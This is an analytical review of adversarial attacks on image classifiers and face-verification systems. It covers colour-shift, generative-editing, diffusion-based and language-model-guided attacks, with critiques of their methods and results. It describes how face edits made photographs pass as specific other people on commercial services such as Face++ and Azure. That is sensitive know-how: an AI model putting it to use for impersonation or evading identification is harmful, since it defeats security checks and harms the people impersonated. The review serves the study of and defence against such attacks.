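Later colour attacks try to avoid the false-looking colours of the hue and saturation shift and to give the attacker more control over which wrong label the classifier outputs. Bhattad and colleagues use a network that other researchers had trained to colour black-and-white photographs. The network receives the lightness of each pixel and some hints, which are small patches of colour at chosen places, and fills in the remaining colours plausibly. The attack starts with hints taken from the original picture, then follows the classifier's gradient to adjust their colours and positions until the classifier gives the coloured picture the attacker's chosen wrong label.

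A road is nearly always grey, but an umbrella can be any colour. The colouring network gives each pixel a probability for every possible colour, and the probabilities are concentrated where the colour is predictable. Bhattad and colleagues divide the picture into eight groups of similar colours and take the hints from the groups whose colours are most predictable. This keeps the road grey and lets the attack change the umbrella's colour. Their preferred version uses 50 hints from four of the eight groups. It made three standard ImageNet networks give the chosen wrong label at least 99.7% of the time, on pictures from ten classes that the networks had classified correctly.

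When the attack used no hints and altered the colouring network itself, the images looked unnatural. An attack aiming for the label "golf cart" tinted the picture green, presumably because golf carts usually stand on grass. Another turned a grey road blue, and the classifier labelled the car on it a tench (a fish), although the car was still plainly visible.

Bhattad and colleagues also built a texture attack. It picks an image from the target class that the network already represents similarly to the victim image, then blends some of that image's texture into the victim. The attack succeeded at least 98% of the time in the white-box setting. Unlike recolouring, it adds fine detail, and the change is harder to describe in words, so it fits less well in the category of semantic change.

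*ColorFool* (Shamsabadi, Sanchez-Matilla and Cavallaro, 2019) returns to random search, which needs no gradients, but restricts how the attack recolours each region. A separate network first divides the image into regions such as wall, sky and person. People keep their colours, because viewers immediately notice odd skin. Vegetation may shift only between green and yellow, and sky and water only between green and blue. Everything else may take any colour. The attack leaves lightness unchanged, using a colour space designed to match human perception better than hue, saturation and value do. The changes start small and grow with each try.

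Their rules made the attack transfer less well. Shamsabadi and colleagues made images against ResNet-50, a widely used network, and ColorFool changed the predicted class for 92% of ImageNet pictures, compared with 89% for the 2018 attack. When they tried the same images on AlexNet, an older network that the attack had never queried, the rates were 59% for ColorFool and 77% for the 2018 attack. They explain that the older attack transfers better because it changes the colour of everything, including the regions most informative to a classifier, but that this makes the colours unnatural.

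Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Natural Color Fool*, wanted large changes that would still look real. They collected colours from photographs of ordinary scenes and stored 20 typical palettes for each of 150 kinds of object. The attack finds the objects in a picture, draws a palette at random for each kind, and mixes the palettes in proportion to the area that each kind covers. It then gives the picture the colours of the mixture with a formula that treats all pixels alike:

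$$x' = T\,(x-\mu_x)+\mu_H$$

Here $x$ is the colour of one pixel, written as three numbers, $\mu_x$ is the average colour of the picture, $\mu_H$ is the average colour of the mixture, and $T$ is a 3×3 matrix chosen to match the spread of the colours. The attack tries 50 mixtures on a substitute model and keeps the most damaging one. It then uses gradients to adjust $T$ slightly, repeats the whole procedure ten times, and submits the best result. The attacker now has twelve numbers to set instead of two. The formula matches only the average and spread of colours over the whole picture, so it doesn't guarantee that a car will have a realistic colour for a car.

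Yuan, Zhang and colleagues compared the attacks on 1,000 ImageNet-style pictures. They made each image against ResNet-18, a small network, and then showed it to others:

| Attack | Errors of VGG-19 | Errors of ResNet-50 | Errors of DeiT-S |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.4% | 7.5% | 5.8% |
| Hue and saturation shift (2018) | 46.9% | 37.0% | 22.2% |
| Colouring network (2019) | 40.8% | 41.2% | 30.4% |
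| ColorFool (2019) | 27.8% | 22.9% | 9.2% |
| Natural Color Fool (2022) | 72.1% | 66.7% | 32.8% |

The paper presents these numbers as attack success rates, but the top row shows that they include images the models misclassify without any attack. Against DeiT-S, a vision transformer, which is a newer design, ColorFool's 9.2% is only 3.4 percentage points above the rate with no attack. Natural Color Fool is clearly the strongest attack in the table. The crude attack from 2018 beats ColorFool on all three networks and roughly matches the colouring network, which is far more complex.

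A pirate's viewers tolerate strange colours, so the pirate gains nothing from keeping skies natural and can simply change the hue until an upload stays up. Natural Color Fool suits an attacker who gets one attempt at an unseen model and must also pass human inspection, but it requires a substitute model, a second network to find the objects, and the skill to run both. None of the piracy and phishing cases described earlier involved anything so elaborate.

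### When colour carries the label

All these attacks rely on the assumption that a recoloured object keeps its label. Hosseini and Poovendran defend it by citing the "shape bias" of human vision, the idea that people categorize things by shape rather than colour. Their evidence is a 1988 study of early word learning. They first say it shows that people who name a new item give more weight to shape than to size or texture, but later cite it for the claim about colour. Even if shape outweighs colour when people name an unfamiliar object, colour may still matter when they recognize a familiar one.

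Psychologists call an object colour-diagnostic if people strongly associate it with a particular colour. *The use of conceptual components in language production* gives bananas and tennis balls as examples, and cars and butterflies as objects for which colour is peripheral. Studies reviewed in *Is “sky” bluer than “grass” is green?* found that people recognize objects faster and more accurately in their typical colours, especially if the objects are colour-diagnostic. A purple banana is still obviously a banana, because hardly anything else has that shape. But many colour-diagnostic objects are round, and *Stored object knowledge and the production of referring expressions* treats these as low in shape diagnosticity, unlike a lobster. If an orange is turned green, its shape won't show whether it is an orange or a lime.

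Shifting the colours of a CIFAR-10 image doesn't change its correct label, because the ten classes are aeroplanes, cars, trucks, ships and six kinds of animal. The 2018 results therefore stand. In ImageNet, a colour shift can change the correct label, because many of the classes are foods, birds or breeds of dog. For example, one class is Granny Smith apples, and most people would give that label to a red apple that had been turned green, so a model would be right to do the same.

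One experiment shows which ImageNet classes are at risk from hue shifts. *Interpretable and Fine-Grained Visual Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) took validation pictures that a network had classified correctly and swapped their colour channels in two ways. One swap turned the red amounts into green, the green into blue and the blue into red, which is exactly a hue shift of a third of the wheel, as in the pixel worked through above. The other is a shift of two thirds. The experiment did not search for shifts that would cause errors. The network no longer recognized any of the 31 redbones, a breed of reddish hound, or any of the 28 potpies. For oranges and for pizzas, it gave the right answer in one case out of 70. Zebras were among the least affected classes, as one would expect, because they are black and white.

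These failures do not all count against the network. The swaps turn an orange sea-green or purple, and a person who saw only the result might well not call it an orange. The redbone's coat colour helps distinguish it from other hounds, so "some kind of dog" may be the best answer anybody could give. But a blue pizza is still a pizza. For a class like "orange", researchers would have to ask people whether the original label still fits. Hosseini and Poovendran relied on their own judgement that the objects stayed recognizable, which is reasonable for CIFAR-10 but would not be for ImageNet.

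The limits in the later attacks don't solve this, because they keep the picture looking natural without ensuring that its label stays correct. ColorFool restricts the colours of people, plants, sky and water. A goldfinch is none of these, so the attack may paint it any colour, and it counts as a success if the model no longer classifies the picture as a goldfinch. Natural Color Fool distinguishes 150 kinds of object, which is too few to give every ImageNet bird and dog breed its own palette. Some of the reported ImageNet successes must therefore be pictures whose correct label had changed, and none of these papers measures how many.

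It is probably not the larger share. *Do Convolutional Neural Networks Learn Class Hierarchy?* (2017) converted ImageNet pictures to greyscale and found that accuracy fell by 60 points for fruits and 67 for prepared dishes, but by only 3 for wheeled vehicles and not at all for seats. A network can therefore manage without colour for a good part of ImageNet. *Assessing The Importance Of Colours For CNNs In Object Recognition* (2020) found on several collections of pictures that wrong colours do more harm than missing ones. Recolouring a picture adds a false clue instead of just removing a real one, as when the blue road led a network to classify a car as a fish.

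A defender could discard colour, and Yuan, Zhang and colleagues tested this on VGG-19 with adversarial images made against a different network. Converting the images to greyscale cut VGG-19's error rate from 57.7% to 37.9% under Natural Color Fool and from 45.8% to 33.6% under the 2018 attack, but raised it from 11.4% to 26.7% on unaltered images. Colour helps a model classify ordinary photographs, so a model that ignores it loses accuracy even when nobody attacks it. The trade-off looks better for classifying vehicles than for classifying fruit, where colour is more informative.

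## Editing faces and street scenes with a generative model

A simple formula can shift a picture's hue or rotate it, but can't add glasses to a face or make it look older. A generative model can learn such edits from labelled photographs. It takes a photograph and a list of numbers, one for each attribute, and returns the photograph with those attributes changed. An attacker can search over these numbers, much as Hosseini and Poovendran searched over shifts in hue and saturation.

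### One number per attribute

*Semantic Adversarial Attacks* (Joshi, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2019) used two such models. The first, a Fader Network, has an encoder that compresses a photograph into a code and a decoder that rebuilds the photograph from the code. During training, another network learns to predict from the code whether the person wears glasses, while the encoder learns to remove that information from the code. The decoder receives the information separately, as a number. After training, changing that number adds or removes glasses, ideally without changing anything else. Joshi and colleagues allowed the number to take any value from −3 to 3.

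Write $G(x,a)$ for the face $x$ redrawn with attribute values $a$, and $f(\cdot)_t$ for the classifier's score for label $t$. With $y$ as the correct label, the attack solves

$$\min_a\;\max\Big(0,\;f(G(x,a))_y-\max_{t\neq y}f(G(x,a))_t\Big)$$

The expression is the correct label's lead over the best wrong label, and it reaches 0 when the lead is gone. (The paper prints the two scores in the opposite order, presumably by mistake, since the expression would then be 0 from the start.)

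In each step, the generator redraws the face and the classifier scores it. The attack follows the gradient back through the classifier to find which pixel changes would shrink the correct label's lead, then through the generator to find which changes in attribute values would produce them. It adjusts the values slightly and repeats until the classifier mislabels the face.

Joshi and colleagues trained a small network to label faces as male or female, using CelebA, a collection of about 200,000 celebrity photographs. They give the network's ordinary accuracy as 99.7% in the main text and 95.6% in the appendix. They attacked it on 500 test photographs and compared the gradient search with the worst of ten random settings. The figures are the network's accuracy under a selection of their attacks.

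| Attributes open to change | Gradient search | Worst of ten random settings |
|---|---|---|
| Eyeglasses | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Age | 35.0% | 96.0% |
| Nose shape | 14.0% | 90.0% |
| Age, chubbiness and pale skin | 1.0% | 81.0% |
| Eyeglasses, age and nose shape, using three networks in a row | 18.0% | 55.6% |
| Five attributes, second generator | 70.4% | 32.8% |
| Six attributes, second generator | 39.4% | 40.4% |

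A generator never rebuilds a face perfectly, so the classifier might be reacting to blur rather than to the edited attribute. The random settings are a partial check on this, because those pictures went through the same generator. With one attribute, the classifier still got 89% to 96% of them right, so redrawing alone explains few of the errors in the first three rows. The row with three networks is less clear, because random settings alone cut accuracy to 55.6%. Joshi and colleagues say that each network adds its own errors and that the pictures lose sharpness. A cleaner control would have passed every photograph through the generator with its attributes unchanged.

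The second generator, AttGAN, produced sharper images. With five attributes, ten random guesses lowered accuracy far more than the gradient search did, as Engstrom and colleagues had found with rotations. The gradient search probably got stuck in a local optimum here too.

Joshi and colleagues do not report testing whether people would still give the edited faces their original labels. This matters most for the last two rows, where the attack could add a moustache, because someone who saw only the edited picture might reasonably call the person a man.

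### Whether more attributes make the attack stronger

Joshi and colleagues conclude that editing more attributes makes the attack stronger. In principle, an extra attribute cannot hurt an attacker who keeps the same generator and searches perfectly, because the attacker can always leave that attribute unchanged. The measurements do not always show this pattern. Changing the nose alone was a stronger attack than running three networks in a row, one of which also changed the nose. The multi-attribute Fader Networks were trained separately from the single-attribute ones, so they differed in more than the number of attributes. With AttGAN, a sixth attribute helped the gradient search but not the random search.

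Joshi and colleagues built a toy problem to control the number of attributes exactly. They made noisy copies of ten handwritten digits, shrunk to 10 by 10 pixels, and trained a small network to separate the digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9. The attack could add changes only along $k$ fixed directions, and the network's accuracy fell as $k$ rose. An attack that instead rescaled the picture along those directions, which is closer to what a generator does, was weaker at every $k$.

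They also proved a limit for a simpler case, a linear classifier that computes a weighted sum of the pixels and answers according to its sign. The weights form a vector $w$ of length 1, the two classes have average pictures $\theta$ and $-\theta$, and $\sigma$ is the spread of the noise around them. The columns of a matrix $U$ hold the attacker's $k$ directions, and no pixel may change by more than $\epsilon$. Then

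$$P(\text{error})\le\exp\left(-\frac{\big(\langle w,\theta\rangle-k\,\|U\|_{\infty,1}\,\|w^{T}U\|_\infty\,\epsilon\big)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

as long as the difference inside the brackets is not negative. The first term, $\langle w,\theta\rangle$, measures how well the classifier separates the classes. The second is a ceiling on how much of that separation the attacker can remove, and it grows with $k$.

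However, even one attribute can be enough if the classifier depends on it heavily. Suppose the classifier gives all $d$ pixels the same weight, $1/\sqrt d$, and the attacker can change only overall brightness. Darkening every pixel by $\epsilon$ lowers the weighted sum by $\epsilon\sqrt d$, which is as far as an attacker could lower it by changing each pixel separately by up to $\epsilon$. Heavy dependence on one attribute may be why editing the nose did so much more damage than editing the glasses.

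Joshi and colleagues also compared their attack with ordinary pixel attacks. They set the pixel attacks' L-infinity limit to 1.74, the largest change their own edits made to any pixel on a scale from −1 to 1. That limit lets an attack replace any photograph with any other at 74% of its contrast. Projected gradient descent still left the classifier 26.2% accurate, compared with 1.0% for the best semantic attack. The pixel attack should have done better with so much freedom, so the comparison is weak evidence that semantic attacks are stronger.

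### Mixing the features of two pictures

An attacker probably has more to gain from fooling face verification, which decides whether two photographs show the same person, than from fooling a gender classifier. In *SemanticAdv*, Qiu, Xiao and colleagues (2019) tried to make a photograph of one person pass as one of another specific person. A verification model turns each face into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and accepts a pair if the two embeddings are close enough. A stricter threshold for closeness lowers the false positive rate, the share of different-person pairs that the model accepts.

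Qiu and colleagues edited CelebA photographs of 1,280 people with StarGAN, another generator, using 17 attributes such as pale skin, blonde hair and an open mouth. They first tried using a single number to move the attributes between their original and edited values. At a false positive rate of one in 1,000, this method succeeded on 0.08% (about one face in 1,280) to 0.31% of attempts against four models.

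They then moved the search inside the generator. The generator's encoder $E$ turns a photograph and its attributes into a feature map, a three-dimensional block of numbers from which the decoder $D$ draws the picture. With $c$ as the original attributes and $c'$ as the edited ones, the attack mixes the two feature maps:

$$x^*=D\big(B\odot E(x,c)+(1-B)\odot E(x,c')\big)$$

The symbol $\odot$ means element-by-element multiplication. $B$ holds a separate weight between 0 and 1 for every number in the feature map, so one number can come from the original face and its neighbour from the edited one. The attack adjusts $B$ to bring the embedding of $x^*$ close to the target person's, and penalizes large differences between weights at neighbouring positions.

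The attack succeeded for all 1,280 people when success with any one of the 17 attributes counted. The average success rate for a single attribute was about 99% or more at a false positive rate of one in 1,000, and between 77% and 96% at one in 10,000. At the stricter rate, skin colour and glasses worked better than an open mouth or arched eyebrows. Qiu and colleagues infer that the models recognize local shapes more robustly than colours. Another possible reason is that an edit to the whole face changes more of the feature map, so the weights can affect more of it.

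Qiu and colleagues properly controlled for reconstruction error by submitting the redrawn faces and the ordinary edited faces without adjusting any weights. At most 0.31% passed as the target, so reconstruction error did not cause the attack's successes. This is unsurprising for a targeted attack, since random blur is unlikely to make one person look like a particular other person.

The street-scene test used a segmentation model, which labels every pixel as road, car, pedestrian and so on. The generator produces an image from a map of such labels. Qiu and colleagues drew a car into the map next to a pedestrian, then mixed the features for the maps with and without the car. The pedestrian was still visible in the resulting image, but the segmentation model no longer labeled one. In a second image, a car inserted the same way led the model to label a cyclist as a pedestrian. Qiu and colleagues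 show only these two examples and give no success rate. An attacker would also have to alter the image between the camera and the model, and anyone with that much access to a car could do harm more directly.

### Noise behind a semantic name

The control that rules out reconstruction as the cause also rules out the named attribute, because ordinary edits almost never fool the model. Qiu and colleagues attribute the attack's success to adversarial perturbations added through the mixing. With a separate weight for every feature, an attack labelled "pale skin" could produce a computed pattern much like pixel noise.

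| Attack | Values set per picture |
|---|---|
| Joshi and colleagues, gender classifier | 1 to 6 |
| Qiu and colleagues, sliding the attribute | 1 |
| Qiu and colleagues, mixing features of street scenes | 262,144 |

For the street scenes, the feature map is a 16-by-16 grid with 1,024 numbers at each position, or 262,144 in total. The pictures, at 256 by 256 pixels with three colours, contain only 196,608 values, so the attack has more numbers to set than an ordinary pixel attack would. The smoothness penalty only partly limits this freedom, because it compares neighbouring positions but does not tie together the 1,024 weights at a single position. Joshi and colleagues' attack avoids this problem because it sets only six numbers, too few to tailor a pattern to each pixel.

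*Generating Semantic Adversarial Examples via Feature Manipulation* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) encodes a face as a feature map of 256 grids of 64 by 64 numbers, more than a million in total, but its attack only has to search for a single number. The attack picks one grid, such as one that controls smiling, and adds the same amount to every number in it. It finds that amount by random search, using only the attacked model's outputs.

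JPEG compression, blurring and coarser colours tend to remove fine noise. In Qiu and colleagues' tests, SemanticAdv images survived these filters better than images from a standard pixel attack, which suggests that SemanticAdv's perturbations are not fine noise. When the researchers instead edited faces first and then added ordinary pixel noise, the images transferred to other models less well than SemanticAdv's. Mixing features most likely produces broad patterns, located where the edit guides them, that differ from both ordinary noise and the edit itself.

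Two other defences did badly. A detector based on facial attributes flagged 8% of the SemanticAdv images and 10% of unaltered ones, so it was useless. A classifier adversarially trained against small pixel changes was 46.7% accurate under that kind of attack but only 10% accurate under SemanticAdv. This second test covered just ten people, and the reported percentages are consistent with a test set of 30 photographs, which would mean the classifier got three right under SemanticAdv.

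The attack also worked on commercial services that the researchers had not queried while making the images. The table shows the share of images that passed as the target person.

| Image submitted | Face++ | AliYun | Microsoft Azure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered photograph | 2.0% | 0.5% | 0% |
| Ordinary edit | 4.2% | 0.5% | 0% |
| Best pixel attack | 56.1% | 30.0% | 12.0% |
| SemanticAdv | 67.7% | 36.5% | 15.6% |

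The figures for Face++ and AliYun are based on a false positive rate of one in 1,000, and Azure's are based on its midpoint score of 0.5. To make these images transfer, Qiu and colleagues had to push them well past their own model's threshold, which made the changes easier to see. When people saw each image briefly beside the original, they chose the SemanticAdv image as the more reasonable-looking in 39% of trials, where 50% would mean they could not tell the two apart. The services have had years to change since then, so the success rates may not describe them now.

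### Face recognition in 2025 and 2026

Recent attacks mostly use stronger generators. In *Non-Adaptive Adversarial Face Generation*, Kim, Paik and colleagues (2025) generate new faces instead of editing a given photograph. The faces look unlike the target person but pass as that person, and the attacker can choose attributes such as gender. They sent a single batch of 100 face images to Amazon's CompareFaces service, without adjusting any in response to the results, and report a success rate of over 93% at the default threshold. This shows that impersonating a chosen person on a commercial service was still possible.

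Several newer attacks use diffusion models, which build a picture by removing noise in steps. One reason for the switch, according to *DiffAttack* (2026), is that older generators typically need retraining for each new target person. The hidden-noise objection also applies to some of these attacks. In *Adv-TGD* (2026), a written description helps keep attributes such as hair consistent but is not the main cause of the change in identity.

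*StyleAT* (Shapira, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) tested directly for hidden noise, comparing DiffPrivate, a leading diffusion attack, with its own attack, BoundStyle. BoundStyle finds the code from which the generator StyleGAN3 redraws a given face, then changes the code so that a recognition model no longer matches the face to another photograph of the same person. A limit $\beta$ on the L2 norm of this change controls the strength of the edit.

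Hidden noise seems to account for part of DiffPrivate's effect but little of BoundStyle's. Filters such as JPEG compression raised a model's accuracy by up to 31.5 percentage points under DiffPrivate, but by no more than 6 under BoundStyle. Adding pixel noise during training helped by up to 9.3 points against DiffPrivate but made only about one point of difference against BoundStyle. DiffPrivate's changes also contained more fine detail, while BoundStyle's main directions of change corresponded to things people can name, such as age, lighting and head pose.

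Shapira and colleagues attacked seven recognition models on 372 pairs of photographs from two collections, LFW and VGG-Face. They also asked 181 people whether pairs from both collections showed the same person. The table shows the share of same-person pairs that the models and the people correctly identified.

| Strength of edit ($\beta$) | Seven models, LFW | Seven models, VGG-Face | People, both collections |
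|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 99.1–99.5% | 97.4–100% | about 85% |
| 1 | 90.3–94.9% | 75.6–85.3% | 64.8% |
| 1.5 | 83.3–88.9% | 67.3–80.8% | 57.3% |
| 2 | 69.4–78.7% | 52.6–65.4% | 48.2% |
| 3 | 39.5–52.6% | 32.0–45.5% | 33.2% |

The strongest edits cut the models' accuracy by more than half, and people did no better. Many of these pictures no longer look like the same person, so they are not semantic adversarial examples in the sense used here. Shapira and colleagues describe the strongest setting as a stress test rather than a realistic scenario. Even the mildest edits lowered people's accuracy by about 20 percentage points, compared with 4 to 9 points for the models on LFW and 15 to 23 on VGG-Face. Some edits must still fool a model without fooling people, but these averages do not show how many.

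BoundStyle and DiffPrivate both alter a digital file, which limits who can use them. A banned visitor at a guarded entrance could put on glasses or dye their hair, but could not change the width of their face to match a computed edit. Shapira and colleagues consider people who upload photographs to social media or to an online identity check. Someone who wants to post pictures without being identified by software has a reason to use such edits, but also wants friends to recognize them. Friends would probably be better at this than the strangers in the study, who had only a pair of photographs to compare.

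## Finding failures with written editing instructions

The generators in the face attacks could change only a fixed list of attributes, such as glasses or age. Newer image editors can alter a photograph to follow an instruction in ordinary English, such as "put the truck in thick fog". *Discovering Natural Transformation Vulnerabilities in Black-Box Vision Models* (Song, Go and Jung, 2026) uses such an editor in its Adversarial Scenario Attack. A language model writes the instructions, the editor carries them out, and the attacked classifier's confidence scores determine which instructions to develop further. Each error therefore comes with a sentence describing the change. Most earlier attacks with modern image generators lacked such a description because they searched the numbers inside the generator.

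### Searching inside a diffusion model

A diffusion model learns to remove noise from pictures. In training, an encoder compresses each picture into a smaller block of numbers, called a latent, and a program mixes random noise into it:

$$z_t=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,z_0+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\varepsilon$$

Here $z_0$ is the clean latent, $\varepsilon$ is the noise, and $\bar\alpha_t$ shrinks towards 0 as the step number $t$ rises, so the latent is almost pure noise at the last step. A network learns to predict the noise from the noisy latent and a caption. To make a new picture, the model starts with pure noise, removes some of the predicted noise at each step, and decodes the final latent into pixels.

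To edit a photograph, a program needs a noisy latent that it can denoise back into that photograph. If the denoising steps involve no randomness, the program can find such a latent by running them in reverse, a process called inversion. *Enhancing Diffusion-based Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks via Adversary Preferences Alignment* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) shows that denoising an inverted latent nearly reproduces the photograph, but that a slight change to the latent can produce a visibly different picture.

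ACA, an attack from 2023, uses this. As Jiang and colleagues describe it, the attack inverts the photograph, adjusts the noisy latent along the gradient of a substitute classifier, and denoises the result. Computing the exact gradient would take a great deal of memory because it requires backpropagating through every denoising step. ACA instead estimates it as a multiple of the gradient at the final latent.

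Chen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Diffusion Models for Imperceptible and Transferable Adversarial Attack*, introduced DiffAttack, which is unrelated to the 2026 attack on face recognition of the same name. It inverts the photograph by only 5 of 20 steps, because going further back distorts the picture, and then adjusts the latent 30 times. Each adjustment serves three aims:

- It raises the substitute classifier's loss.
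- It weakens the link between the label and the object. The generator's "cross-attention" records how strongly each part of the picture relates to each word of the caption, and the attack spreads the label's share evenly over the picture. The hope is that a change which confuses the generator about where the object is will also confuse unseen classifiers.
- It keeps the "self-attention", which reflects the picture's layout, close to that of the original.

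DiffAttack images made against ResNet-50 lowered the average accuracy of ten other networks from about 89% on unaltered pictures to 39.2%. The best pixel attack in the comparison lowered it to 40.9%, so DiffAttack's advantage was mostly that its images showed less noise. With Inception-v3 as the substitute, two pixel attacks transferred better than DiffAttack.

The objection to Qiu and colleagues' mixing of facial features also applies to ACA and DiffAttack. Each search adjusts thousands of numbers, so it may find a computed pattern instead of a semantic change. One remedy is to restrict the search to changes that can be named. *Systematic Discovery of Semantic Attacks in Online Map Construction through Conditional Diffusion* (2026) does this for software that maps the road from a car's cameras. The attack keeps the road layout fixed, because an attacker cannot change it, and steers the latent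 towards shadows and surface textures.

### One photograph through a round

Song and colleagues search over sentences instead of the latent. Their attacker cannot see inside the classifier but can query it up to 100 times per photograph, and each query returns the classifier's confidence in every class. They use Gemma 4 E4B as the language model and FLUX.2 [klein] 9B-KV as the editor, both without further training.

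The language model looks at the photograph, its correct label and a record of earlier attempts. It then proposes one edit of each of three kinds: a new background, different weather or atmosphere, and a different material or colour. Its own instructions forbid it to replace the object, to ask for another class by name or to request unnatural damage to the picture. Write $G(x,p)$ for photograph $x$ after the editor has applied instruction $p$, $F_c$ for the classifier's confidence in class $c$, and $y$ for the correct label. The score of an instruction is

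$$J(p)=\max_{c\neq y}F_c\big(G(x,p)\big)-F_y\big(G(x,p)\big)$$

This is the best wrong label's lead over the correct one. It is negative while the classifier is right and positive once it errs.

Suppose the photograph shows a pickup truck. With invented instructions and scores, the first round might go like this:

| Query | Instruction | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A gravel quarry in the background | −0.35 |
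| 2 | Thick fog at dusk | −0.10 |
| 3 | Dull, rust-brown paint | −0.50 |
| 4 | Fog and quarry | −0.04 |
| 5 | Fog, quarry and rust-brown paint | 0.08 |

None of the single edits fools the classifier, but fog comes closest, so the attack records fog as the winner and the other two as losers. It then adds the next best edit, the quarry, to the fog and keeps the combination because the score improves. Adding the paint raises the score above zero, so the classifier mislabels the truck.

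Before the attack counts an edited picture as a success, the language model compares it with the original. It checks that the edit is a plausible result of the instruction, that the main object is still the same, and that only the intended things have changed. If it rejects the picture, it adds a sentence to the record explaining why, and the search continues.

If no combination succeeds, the language model proposes three new edits. It makes the kind of edit that worked best more specific, perhaps by asking for low fog lit by headlights, and avoids whatever the less successful edits had in common. The search keeps the best combination so far. When a new edit is of the same kind as one already in the combination, it replaces the old one, so the truck is never shown in fog and bright sunshine at once.

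### How often it works

Song and colleagues ran the attack on 1,000 ImageNet-style photographs and eight classifiers. They compared it with four earlier attacks that also query the classifier, of which MCGAttack was generally the strongest. The table gives results for five of the classifiers, with the average number of queries per successful attempt in brackets.

| Classifier | Adversarial Scenario Attack | MCGAttack |
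|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 94.1% (9.1) | 82.6% (4.2) |
| ConvNeXt | 87.2% (13.8) | 49.4% (30.0) |
| Swin | 89.3% (12.8) | 23.8% (30.8) |
| MambaVision | 77.9% (14.5) | 20.9% (34.7) |
| Inception-ResNet, adversarially trained | 95.9% (7.8) | 44.3% (24.2) |

A first round uses at most five queries, so most successes probably came within a few rounds. The averages leave out the failures, which presumably used all 100 queries. With those included, the attack averaged about 14 queries per photograph on ResNet-50 and 33 on MambaVision. The two adversarially trained classifiers, both older designs, were the easiest to fool. As with colour shifts and rotations, training against small pixel changes seems to have given no protection.

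The paper does not state the denominator of these rates. It cannot be exactly 1,000 photographs, because ConvNeXt's unrounded rate of 87.22% would then mean 872.2 photographs. Song and colleagues probably, and rightly, left out the photographs that each classifier got wrong before the attack.

The comparison with MCGAttack is weak evidence about which search is better. The earlier attacks mostly work within a norm bound, whereas the Adversarial Scenario Attack can replace the whole background, so it ought to succeed more often. The cap of 100 queries also favours it, because pixel attacks of this kind can need thousands.

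*Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) offers a fairer comparison. Its attack also queries the classifier, but uses the outputs to adjust a diffusion model's latent. It sets no limit on the final change in pixels. With up to 720 queries per photograph, it cut ResNet-50's accuracy to 10.3%. The written instructions still compare well, since their 94.1% success rate would leave accuracy at roughly 5% or 6% with far fewer queries, but they also change the picture more visibly.

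Song and colleagues also report that their attack needs no advance training and takes 26 seconds per image, while MCGAttack needs over 19 hours of training and then about 17 minutes per image. These figures count only training done specifically for the attack. Developing the language model and the editor took far more computation, but an attacker doesn't have to repeat that work.

On classifiers that the search had not queried, the edited pictures succeeded somewhat less often than those of ACA and DiffAttack, which use the source classifier's gradients. The table gives the average success rate on the ten other classifiers, calculated from Song and colleagues' results. The last column is an automated measure of how similar the altered pictures are to the originals, where 1 means identical.

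| Attack | Made on Swin | Made on ConvNeXt | Made on ViM | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Color Fool | 32% | 37% | 33% | 0.95–0.96 |
| ACA | 60% | 63% | 59% | 0.51–0.53 |
| DiffAttack | 55% | 74% | 52% | 0.63–0.76 |
| Adversarial Scenario Attack | 53% | 54% | 49% | 0.78–0.80 |

ACA's low similarity suggests that it often changes a picture's content, which makes its successes harder to interpret. Natural Color Fool keeps pictures much closer to the originals but fools other classifiers less often.

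### Whether the edited pictures keep their labels

No people checked the edited images in Song and colleagues' experiments, which were scored only automatically, whereas Fazlija and colleagues asked people to rate images from ACA and DiffAttack. The same language model proposed and approved Song and colleagues' edits, so it can propose fog that makes a truck unrecognizable and then approve the edit. Background edits are the least likely to change the correct label, because the object itself should stay the same. Heavy fog may hide the details that distinguish one kind of truck from another, and a new colour can change the correct label of a fruit or a dog.

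The wrong answer may also be defensible. If an instruction places a dog on a beach and the classifier answers "seashore", which is an ImageNet class, the answer describes the picture correctly. Song and colleagues partly address this by counting the attack as a failure if the classifier names a category that the instruction explicitly mentioned. Between 0.9% and 6.5% of instructions explicitly mentioned a category. This check might still miss an instruction that says "beach", because the class is called "seashore".

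Song and colleagues report no control like Qiu and colleagues'. The equivalent here would be to instruct the editor to redraw each photograph without changing anything. The share of errors caused by the named edit is therefore unknown, but probably large, because choosing better instructions clearly raised the success rate.

### Using an instruction again

An instruction found on one photograph can be tried on others, unlike noise computed for a single picture. Song and colleagues applied the successful instructions from the main experiment unchanged to 21,500 new photographs, 50 from each of 430 ImageNet classes. Each photograph received an instruction found for its own class. They then tested eleven classifiers on the edited photographs, including the one used in the search.

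| Classifier used in the search | Full attack | Without combining edits | Without guidance or combining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swin | 43.4% | 35.3% | 31.1% |
| ConvNeXt | 43.8% | 37.4% | 31.3% |
| ViM | 41.8% | 35.5% | 26.7% |

These error rates are averages over the eleven classifiers. In the last column, the language model had neither the three kinds of edit to work from nor feedback about what had worked before.

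These error rates overstate the effect of the editing instructions. Song and colleagues count every edited photograph that a classifier gets wrong, including those it got wrong before editing, and they don't report an error rate for the unedited photographs. In Engstrom and colleagues' tests, an ordinary ImageNet classifier misclassified 24% of unaltered pictures. ResNet-50 misclassified 47% to 50% of the edited photographs, so if its error rate on the originals was also about 24%, the edits account for only about half of its errors. Newer classifiers make fewer mistakes on ordinary photographs, but they also made fewer in this test, with ConvNeXt misclassifying 31% to 35%.

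The gap between the full attack and the weaker versions is also hard to interpret. When a version found no instruction for a class, all 50 photographs of that class counted as failures for that version. The weaker versions succeeded less often in the main experiment, so they presumably had more classes without an instruction. Some of the gap therefore reflects how many classes each version covered, and the instructions may differ less in quality than the table suggests.

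The choice of classifier used in the search made almost no difference. Swin misclassified 36.7% of photographs edited with instructions found by attacking Swin itself, and 36.9% of those edited with instructions found by attacking ConvNeXt. Song and colleagues conclude that different classifiers share the same weaknesses. But the error rates would also be similar if the edits made the photographs hard for anyone to recognize. Showing people a sample of the edited photographs would settle which explanation is right.

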